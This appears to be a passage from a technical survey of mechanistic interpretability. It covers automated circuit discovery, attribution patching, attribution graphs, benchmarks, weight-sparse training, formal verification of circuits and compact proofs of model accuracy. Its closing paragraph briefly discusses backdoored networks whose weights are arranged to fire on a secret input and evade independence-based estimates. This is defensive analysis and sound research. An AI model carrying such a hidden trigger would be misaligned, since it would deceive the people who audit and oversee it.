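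ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) automated the search for a circuit. It starts with the full graph and a set of prompt pairs, and corrupts one edge at a time. If the corruption changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays corrupted during all later tests. Otherwise ACDC restores it. An edge's score is the output change that corrupting it causes when ACDC tests it, and each test takes one run per prompt pair.

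On max(a, b), ACDC removes whichever path it tests first and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour but doesn't show that the removed path would have worked equally well.

Small errors also add up. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC on a task in which Pythia models have to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. For Pythia-410m they set τ to about 0.00025, and the finished circuit's output differed from the full model's by 0.29 on the same scale, over 1,000 times τ. Moving τ one step up or down their grid changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three. Extracting circuits from five models took about 736 GPU-hours in total.

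### Replacing model runs with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. For an edge from node u to node v, *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes the score as a first-order approximation:

score(u → v) = (x_u − x_u′) · ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u and x_u′ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the last factor is the rate at which the task measure L changes with the input to v. Two forward runs and one backward pass per prompt pair provide all the numbers needed, however many edges there are.

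The estimate assumes that the slope is constant over the whole change. Suppose the output is min(1, x), with x = 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The slope at x = 2 is zero, so EAP gives a score of 0, although the output changes by 1. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Here the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses five points. A variant that interpolates each layer's activations separately multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers, so five points require 60 passes for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small.

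Averaging does not solve the problem of redundant paths. The earlier network for max(a, b) in effect computes b + max(0, a − b). When a = b = 1, the ReLU unit's input is 0, where standard software sets the slope to 0. EAP therefore attributes the whole output to b and none to a. EAP-IG does the same, because a and b are equal at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If a network instead computes a + max(0, b − a), which is the same function, the scores are reversed.

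Smooth activations cause errors too, because the slope changes gradually. For an output of a², raising a from 1 to 2 changes the output by 3, and the slope at 1 predicts a change of 2. Adding half the second derivative times the square of the change in a gives the missing 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies this correction to language models, which requires one extra backward pass per component. The paper also uses a version that divides the change into five smaller steps. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

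| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well for IOI on two of the models but barely helps with factual recall, and on Pythia-410M a single correction overshoots. Errors of this size can change which heads are included in a circuit. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by its gradient, and the correction moved it to 12th. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from curvature in the layers after the patched component. When they used only a neuron's own curvature, the error rose above 750%.

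### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks are large units, and each can take part in many unrelated computations. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, introduced a method for drawing more detailed graphs. The researchers first train a transcoder, which imitates the model's MLP blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives a replacement model.

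For one prompt, the attention weights and normalisation factors are then fixed at their values from the original run, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens. An edge's score is one of these contributions. For example, if a feature has activation 2 and a total weight of 0.3 to a later feature, the edge between them scores 0.6. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes the edges between all active features, input tokens and possible next words. It also includes error nodes for the part of the MLP output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Building a graph takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each node that receives edges. Training the transcoder takes far more compute.

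These graphs handle some redundancy better than patching does. Suppose a feature is on when 0.8a + 0.8b is above 0.5, and a = b = 1. The graph shows two edges of 0.8, whereas a patching test that removes either input alone leaves the feature on. But the graph does not show that one input would be enough. If the features instead compute b + max(0, a − b), the graph shows only the edge from b, because max(0, a − b) is 0 and the graph leaves out inactive features.

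The main risk is that the replacement model produces the right answer in a different way from the original. Fixing the attention weights also prevents the graph from explaining why a head attended to one word instead of another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' notes on the method, reports that it gives satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts and that features that prevent an output are hard to interpret.

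### Regression on recorded activations

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations of N components on many prompts and predicts each component from a weighted sum of earlier ones. If X holds the recordings, it looks for the matrix A that minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

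where only earlier components can have nonzero weights into later ones. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets weak ones to exactly zero. The weight A[i, j] is the score of the edge from i to j. The method needs one forward run per prompt and no backward passes or corrupted prompts. The regression itself takes additional computation but doesn't run the model.

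If a and b are equal on every recorded prompt, the regression can't identify which one an output of max(a, b) comes from. Dividing the weight between them in any proportion fits equally well and has the same penalty. Prompts on which a and b differ would help, but the regression may still draw an edge between two recorded components that are correlated only because an unrecorded one drives both. In GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suspect that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

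*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. InterpBench's builders compile a program into a transformer's weights, then train a new transformer to carry out the same computation with more ordinary-looking weights. The test used 16 such models and one for indirect object identification (IOI).

| Method | Average number of wrong edges | Average time |
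|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. About 81% of its errors were missing edges. A nonlinear version reduced the average number of wrong edges to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long. The test models are small and have sparse circuits by design, which favours a method that finds a few strong connections.

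### Benchmark scores on language models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* also notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Benchmarks therefore mostly measure how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues keep a method's top-scoring edges and set the others to their values on a corrupted prompt. If m is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

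f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with every edge corrupted. A circuit that matches the full network on this measure has f = 1. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes and report the average distance from 1, so lower is better.

The table combines their baselines with a result from a competition on the same benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The last column is for a transformer with a known IOI circuit and gives the probability that a random edge in the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. Higher is better, and 0.5 is chance.

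| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
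| Filtered EAP-IG | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – | – |

Exact patching had one of the best scores on GPT-2 but did poorly on Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its long running time forced them to use too few examples, and that testing edges separately is a poor way to predict the effect of removing many together. The filtered version of EAP-IG drops edges whose scores change sign between samples and chooses more carefully among the rest. It equalled the best score on Qwen but did much worse than plain EAP on the multiple-choice task with Llama.

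The results also depend on the replacement values. On GPT-2, EAP scores 0.03 when it replaces activations with those from corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it uses average activations. Part of this gap comes from the benchmark, which also uses corrupted prompts.

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods for ranking attention heads on five tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their measures, which give more weight to small circuits, include how much removing a circuit damages the behaviour. On this measure, JuntaLearner with one setting per model averaged 0.65, exact patching 0.64, EAP 0.56 and EAP-IG 0.51. Accounting for interactions between heads therefore gave almost no average improvement over exact patching. EAP-IG, the best method overall in the 2025 benchmark, scored below plain EAP.

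Even for one model and one task, the choice of summary measure can change the ranking. For subject–verb agreement in Qwen3, one set of circuits reproduced the behaviour at every size, while another failed with less than about 1% of the components and overshot the full model at larger sizes. The second set ranked higher on both of the 2025 benchmark's measures, but the first ranked higher when small circuits counted for more.

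### Different circuits for one behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from two independent samples of words in the same frequency range had an average overlap of only 0.385. The average was 0.366 for words in different ranges, so most of the variation between circuits did not come from word frequency.

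The differences had little effect on behaviour. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most frequency ranges achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Edges that appeared for only one range improved accuracy on the other ranges almost as much as on that one. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits, much as it picks one of the two paths in max(a, b). However, transfer was imperfect in Pythia-1.4b, where circuits found with common words were right on 71.7% of prompts with rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words.

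A circuit's apparent quality also depends on which edges the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected node, including edges that the search rejected. In these experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. The search method also had a large effect. In Pythia models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so its top edges may not form connected paths.

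In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, on six tasks and five models. With EAP-IG and circuits containing 10% of the heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of each circuit's components appeared for at least half of the examples. The same components also appeared for other tasks, and removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the median share of recurring neurons was only 3.9%.

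The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching, another gradient-based method, had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Some variation across inputs may come from combining cases that the model handles differently. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that earlier methods treat a component as equally relevant at every position in the prompt. These methods give a head that matters only at the second name in an IOI sentence one score for the whole sentence.

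### What circuits have predicted

A circuit can be useful even when other circuits are also valid. In the Pythia experiments, every circuit did better than 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing its edges reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct tests had confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuit search detected the difference. So the method can find separate mechanisms, at least in small models that clearly have them.

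Circuits have also helped to predict errors. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B on 64 types of addition problem, one for each combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. The scores formed about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. A model that used a + b = b + a should treat the two alike, so Sun expected a gap in accuracy between them and found one, which exceeded 20% for some pairs of lengths. This correlation doesn't establish that the differing edges cause the errors.

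Yin and colleagues used their regression to remove gender bias from classifiers that predicted people's professions. The classifiers had been trained on biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. They ranked features in one layer by their weight in the prediction, identified by hand those related to gender, and set them to zero. For Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on balanced data rose from 70.8% to 81.5%, and to 96.9% after they retrained the classifier on the remaining features. A simpler method that fits a classifier to a few selected features reached 95.0%. The experiment used only one layer, so it supports the choice of features but provides little evidence about whether the edges between layers are right.

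### Training networks with sparse weights

Another approach is to train the network so that its graph is easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. On a set of simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar ability to predict text. Removing only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance, so the rest of the network could not easily make up for their loss.

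According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as a dense model of comparable capability, so with a fixed budget the sparse model is much less capable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's remaining weights one at a time, a far larger share than in dense models.

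Another option, which takes less compute, is to retrain an existing model so that one behaviour depends on fewer edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does this by alternating between pruning and retraining. The median circuit had 38 edges for IOI, 234 for subject–verb agreement and 497 for completing a program's documentation. Accuracy on the documentation task stayed at 100% until a check on the model's capabilities stopped the pruning, and accuracy on agreement sometimes improved. The circuits were not always minimal, since one with 12 edges contained a 3-edge circuit that also reproduced the behaviour. The IOI circuit lacked some parts of the mechanism that earlier researchers had found in the original model.

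One method for explaining an existing dense model without changing it is to train a weight-sparse transformer alongside it. Linear maps called bridges convert between the two models' internal values, and the training aims to make mixed sequences of sparse and dense layers predict text well. This encourages the two models to use corresponding values, but good predictions alone do not guarantee that a circuit in the sparse model matches one in the dense model.

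## Proving that a circuit or explanation is correct

The benchmarks in the last section score a circuit on a sample of prompts, so even a perfect score is little evidence about other inputs. There are two main ways to get a guarantee. One is to give a verifier both the network and the circuit and have it bound how far their outputs can differ. The other is to use an explanation of a network to prove that the network is accurate, and to judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the proved accuracy is to the true accuracy.

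### Joining a network to its circuit

Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, who wrote *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, took the first approach in February 2026. They join the full network to a copy of itself, much as in the earlier test for dependence on an input. In the copy, every component outside the circuit has a fixed value, usually 0. Both networks read the same input z, and the verifier tries to prove that

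|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in a chosen region,

where f is the network's output, f_C is the circuit's output and δ is a tolerance.

One candidate circuit for the earlier network, which computes the larger of two inputs as h₁ + h₂ − h₃, is {h₁, h₂}. The two outputs differ by exactly h₃ = max(0, −x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, h₃ is 0 and the circuit is exactly right. If the inputs can go down to −0.1, the circuit can be off by up to 0.1, so it passes with δ = 0.1 and fails with δ = 0.05. A test at (0.5, 0.3) alone would show no difference.

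Fixing the outside components at 0 is somewhat arbitrary, since a component may never be 0 in normal use. A second test keeps the circuit's input x fixed and patches the outside components with the values they take on another input z. The full network runs on z and passes those values to the copy, and the verifier checks every z in a region. In the example, with x = (0.5, 0.3) and z ranging from −0.1 to 1 in each coordinate, h₃ can be anything from 0 to 0.1, so the circuit's output lies between 0.4 and 0.5. To vary the input and the patched values at once, Hadad and colleagues join three branches instead of two.

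### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A guarantee of faithfulness is easy to get for a large circuit, because the whole network always agrees with itself. The circuit also has to be small, and there are several things this could mean. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network that has two 0/1 inputs and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

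The output is the XOR of all six components, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network computes x₂. A circuit is any subset of the components, and it is faithful if its XOR is x₂ on all four inputs. Of the 64 subsets, 16 are faithful.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example | Number of such circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
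| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | all six components | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | {v₁} | 1 |

The full network is only quasi-minimal because removing v₆ changes nothing. Removing any single component from {v₁, v₂, v₃} breaks the circuit, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful on its own. No proper subset of {v₂, v₄} is faithful, but the circuit is twice as large as {v₁}.

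Hadad and colleagues use {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but this seems to be a mistake. Removing any one of the five either eliminates v₁ or leaves one member of a pair without its partner, so the circuit is also locally minimal. An example that separates quasi-minimality from local minimality needs to include v₆.

### When greedy removal works

The usual search tries to remove each component once. On the XOR network, it removes only v₆, whatever the order, and leaves five components when one would be enough. Repeating the search until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but it takes up to about n² checks for n components instead of n, and on this network it leaves the same five components.

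If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, then the single-pass search always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Sufficient reasons are monotonic in the same way, since adding features to one leaves it sufficient. Suppose that the final circuit C contains a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let c be a component that is in C but not in C′. When the search tested c, the circuit that remained without c still contained all of C′. By monotonicity that circuit was faithful, so the search would have removed c, which contradicts c being in C.

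Faithfulness is not monotonic in general, but Hadad and colleagues prove that it is monotonic under a stricter test, which requires the circuit to match the network for every input in one region and every patching of the outside components from another. Adding a component to the circuit replaces its patched value with a computed one. If the patching already covered every value the component can compute, a circuit that passed the test still passes after the addition.

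This needs two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, which is easy to arrange, and any values that the components can take separately must also be able to occur together, which is a demanding requirement. In the network that computes the larger of two inputs, h₂ and h₃ can each be positive but never at the same time. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer's values determine the second's, so the condition can hold exactly only if the second layer stays constant over the whole patching region. The digit classifier in the experiments has two hidden layers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. One workaround is to let each outside component vary independently within interval bounds computed layer by layer, though wider ranges make faithfulness harder to prove.

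Monotonicity can also be used to bound the size of the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks every circuit, and with monotonicity we only need to check that removing the group breaks the full network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. The smallest set that does so is a minimum hitting set, and Hadad and colleagues prove that it is also a smallest faithful circuit.

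This works on the earlier network for "x or y" because its hidden units only add to the sum that produces a "yes". Its smallest blocking sets are {h₂} and {h₁, h₃}. The smallest sets that hit both are {h₁, h₂} and {h₂, h₃}, which are the two minimal circuits found before. The method gives a wrong answer on the XOR network. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network, which suggests that a circuit needs all five, but v₁ alone is faithful.

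Finding every blocking set is usually infeasible, but an incomplete list still gives a lower bound on circuit size. Hadad and colleagues test groups of one, two and three components, then use a solver to find a minimum hitting set for the blocking sets they found. For 34 components, they test up to 6,579 groups, and the tests can run in parallel. If the verifier certifies the solver's answer as faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists.

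### Results on image networks

The experiments used the verifier α,β-CROWN on networks for four image datasets: CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft). The components were single units for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. For each circuit, the greedy search started from three images and set components outside the circuit to 0. One version of the search checked the circuit only on those images, while the other used the verifier to prove that the circuit's output stayed within the tolerance when every pixel could change by a small amount.

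| Dataset | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: share robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The certified circuits are all robust by construction. The sampled circuits took a fraction of a second each (0.31 seconds for MNIST), but most of them failed when the verifier checked them over the same region. On MNIST, 19% of the sampled circuits passed, while the certified circuits had three more units and took about 2,000 times as much computation.

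The sampled search is a weak baseline because it never tested perturbed images. A search that also tested adversarial images would probably have closed part of the gap with much less computation.

The guarantee is also narrow. For the three classifiers, it covers only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 on MNIST, and it holds only very near the chosen images. Circuits certified over a wider region include most or nearly all of the network. When Hadad and colleagues increased the allowed pixel change on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 units, and none of the sampled circuits were robust. On TaxiNet, doubling the range from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average size to 7.9 of 8 filters.

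In the patching experiments, circuits found by setting outside components to 0 or to their average values were robust in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, checks of these circuits timed out in 31% of cases, which the comparison excludes. Finding certified circuits took between 176 seconds (TaxiNet) and 5,409 seconds (CIFAR-10), and the certified circuits for CIFAR-10 contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

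On MNIST the certified circuits were smaller, with 17.0 units against 20.0 for patching with zeros, probably because the patched values came from images very close to the original, so the components outside the circuit kept nearly their original values. A circuit can pass such a test without a component that the output relies on heavily, if that component's value barely changes within the region. In one of the 50 runs that combined both guarantees, the procedure returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded.

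Those 50 runs, each on a single MNIST image, also compared the search methods. The binary search for quasi-minimal circuits was the fastest but gave the largest circuits. The greedy search gave smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was the slowest. No circuit was smaller than its hitting-set bound, and some greedy circuits matched it. The verifier also certified some of the hitting sets as faithful.

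### Guarantees for language models

No verifier can yet prove that a circuit is correct for a whole language model, but weaker guarantees are available. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that a circuit would stay the same if someone changed a few of the examples used to find it. The method runs an existing circuit search many times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and counts how often each component appears. It includes components that appear in nearly every run, excludes those that almost never do, and leaves the rest undecided.

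Suppose each run deletes each example independently with probability p. If someone edits r examples, a run can change only if at least one edited example survives, which has probability at most 1 − p^r. With p = 0.9 and r = 5, that is about 0.41. A component that appeared in more than 91% of runs before the edits therefore still appears in more than half of them afterwards, whichever five examples changed. The percentages are estimated from a finite number of runs, so this guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

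The certification method treats the circuit search as a black box, so it works on GPT-2 Small. The certified circuits there had up to 80% fewer edges than the usual ones and were at least as accurate. In image networks, the certified circuits' accuracy on unusual images was up to 56% higher. The certificate only shows that the search's result is stable, so a search that returned the same wrong circuit every time would get a perfect certificate.

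In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff check the replacement models behind attribution graphs. They join each MLP block to its transcoder and bound the difference between the two, much as Hadad and colleagues do for circuits. Ladner and Althoff do the same for sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of active features.

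The autoencoders' features are sensitive to wording. After one word in a sentence was replaced with a synonym, the 20 strongest features of GPT-2's autoencoder had an overlap of 0.27 with the original 20 in the worst layer (features in both sets divided by features in either). With a full paraphrase, the overlap was 0.05. The features of Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder changed less, with overlaps of 0.62 and 0.33. Some of the change comes from the model rather than the autoencoder, since GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-word changes.

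For GPT-2, both the proved upper bounds on the reconstruction error and the largest errors that attacks found were greater in later layers, so loose bounds alone don't explain the increase. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bound in the objective cut the proved error by about 90%. It also left only 13.9 features active on average, 81% fewer than before. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive a change of wording.

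Each of these guarantees covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's input region from sampled activations, so a paraphrase whose activations fall outside the region isn't covered. To cover the whole model, everything one block can output would have to fit inside the region verified for the next block. At layer 6, the region is still about five times too small.

### Judging an explanation by the proof it allows

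A language model's average behaviour over many inputs often matters, not just its behaviour near a few of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses explanations to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. Running the model on every input always proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is very long. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than running every input and gives a bound much better than 0%.

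A proof of this kind uses the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out, so the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be useless.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP blocks, and on average they were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The explanation has three parts:

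1. The head attends from the last position to all four numbers. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number is last.
2. The head copies what it attends to into the output, so the number with the most attention normally gets the highest score.
3. The order of the numbers barely matters, and neither does the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing through the head.

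For the input 30, 30, 30, 31, the number 31 gets about 53% of the attention, 3.4 times as much as each 30. That is a fairly narrow majority, but this kind of input is the hardest for the mechanism, apart from very small numbers, which the head copies less reliably.

The first shortcut is to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, instead of four. With the largest number and the last one fixed, whether some wrong answer beats the right one depends on a sum with one term for each position. Replacing all the remaining smaller numbers with whichever of them most favors the wrong answer can't improve the sum, so if the model is right on all the resulting inputs, it is right on the original too. The proof assumes the worst possible order, so it needs to go through roughly 64³ combinations, or about 262,000, a few times. Its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values,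 so Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof.

Shorter proofs cannot depend on examining all three numbers together. For example, they take the worst effect any last number could have through the direct path and add it to every case.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Quantities left unexplained | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 3.4 × 10^7 | 16,000 | 95.3% |
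| Sub-cubic | 2.1 × 10^6 | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to one pattern | 4.2 × 10^6 | 4,000 | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest error bound for attention | 2.1 × 10^6 | 4,000 | 31.6% |

The third column counts the numbers needed to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions hold. The cubic proof lowers the bound by less than five percentage points and uses about four million times less computation. The bound falls quickly with the proofs after it. On models this small, the last two proofs save no computation over the ordinary sub-cubic one. They would save computation only with larger vocabularies and models.

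Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and those that used more of the explanation generally gave shorter proofs. For proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be better for models whose attention was closer to the single pattern in the explanation, which supports using the bound to measure how faithful an explanation is. But the researchers couldn't compress the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs gave no really new insight into the models.

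### How small errors add up

All the models in these experiments were about 99.9% accurate, but the sub-cubic proof's bound was nearly 30 percentage points lower because it combined worst cases that don't happen together. Suppose two parts of a model contribute 10y and −10y, where y is 0 or 1. Their sum is always 0. Bounding the parts separately means adding their minimums, 0 (at y = 0) and −10 (at y = 1), which proves only that the sum is at least −10.

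One remedy is to move the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst case. Here that means adding −10y to 10y first, which gives exactly 0. The sub-cubic proof reaches 70.2% with this trick and 34.9% without it. The explanation is needed to identify which portion is predictable.

The remaining errors may have no structure that a proof could exploit. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, in which one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so simplifying the product to that pattern causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the four matrices separately, to avoid computing their product, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, in which case a short proof can't rule out that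 they do.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how one could generate compact proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which reconstructs the values in many layers from a single shared set of features. If ε is the largest possible error after one layer, the bound for the next is

K·ε + e,

where K is the most that the next layer can stretch a difference and e is the new error there. With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.2. If the layers did not stretch errors and the errors were independent, the typical total would be about 0.03.

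Much of e arises because several features affect the same unit. A ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the separate ReLUs, so a proof that handles features one at a time must allow for the difference. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a typical unit. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the input raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The resulting bounds are informative for single MLP layers but still vacuous for the full model.

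Compact proofs have been more useful for comparing explanations of small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that studied networks trained on the same task, combining elements of a finite group, and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both looked valid. Turning explanations into proofs gives a common scale for comparing them. In later work on these networks, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour the method because it scores accuracy and simplicity together and applies to any causal explanation, whatever technique produced it. They list finding informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem.

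### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what the unexplained parts typically do. The idea goes back to a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on the "presumption of independence". They treat quantities as unrelated by default and revise the estimate whenever they find a relationship.

In the earlier example, h₂ = max(0, x₂) and h₃ = max(0, −x₂), with x₂ equally likely to be positive or negative, so each unit is on half the time. From that alone, one can prove only that both are on between 0% and 50% of the time. Presuming independence gives an estimate of 25%, which someone can correct to 0% after noticing that the two weights have opposite signs. For the errors in a deep network, the same presumption gives a total like the 0.03 above instead of 10.2.

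One example is Wu and colleagues' method for estimating a network's average output without running it. They cite a broad 2025 conjecture by Neyman and others that, for any method of estimating a network's behaviour, some method that works from the network's structure does at least as well. Wu and colleagues' own results are for random weights, where independence is a reasonable starting assumption. They hope such estimates will eventually make it more efficient to train networks against rare failures.

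In a trained network, an estimate that misses a relationship between weights can be far off with no sign of error. A proved bound remains true whatever else we learn about the network, although we may be able to improve it. The difference is largest for a backdoor, where someone has chosen the weights so that many units act together on a secret input. An estimate that assumes independence and doesn't account for this pattern will put the probability of the backdoor triggering far too low.
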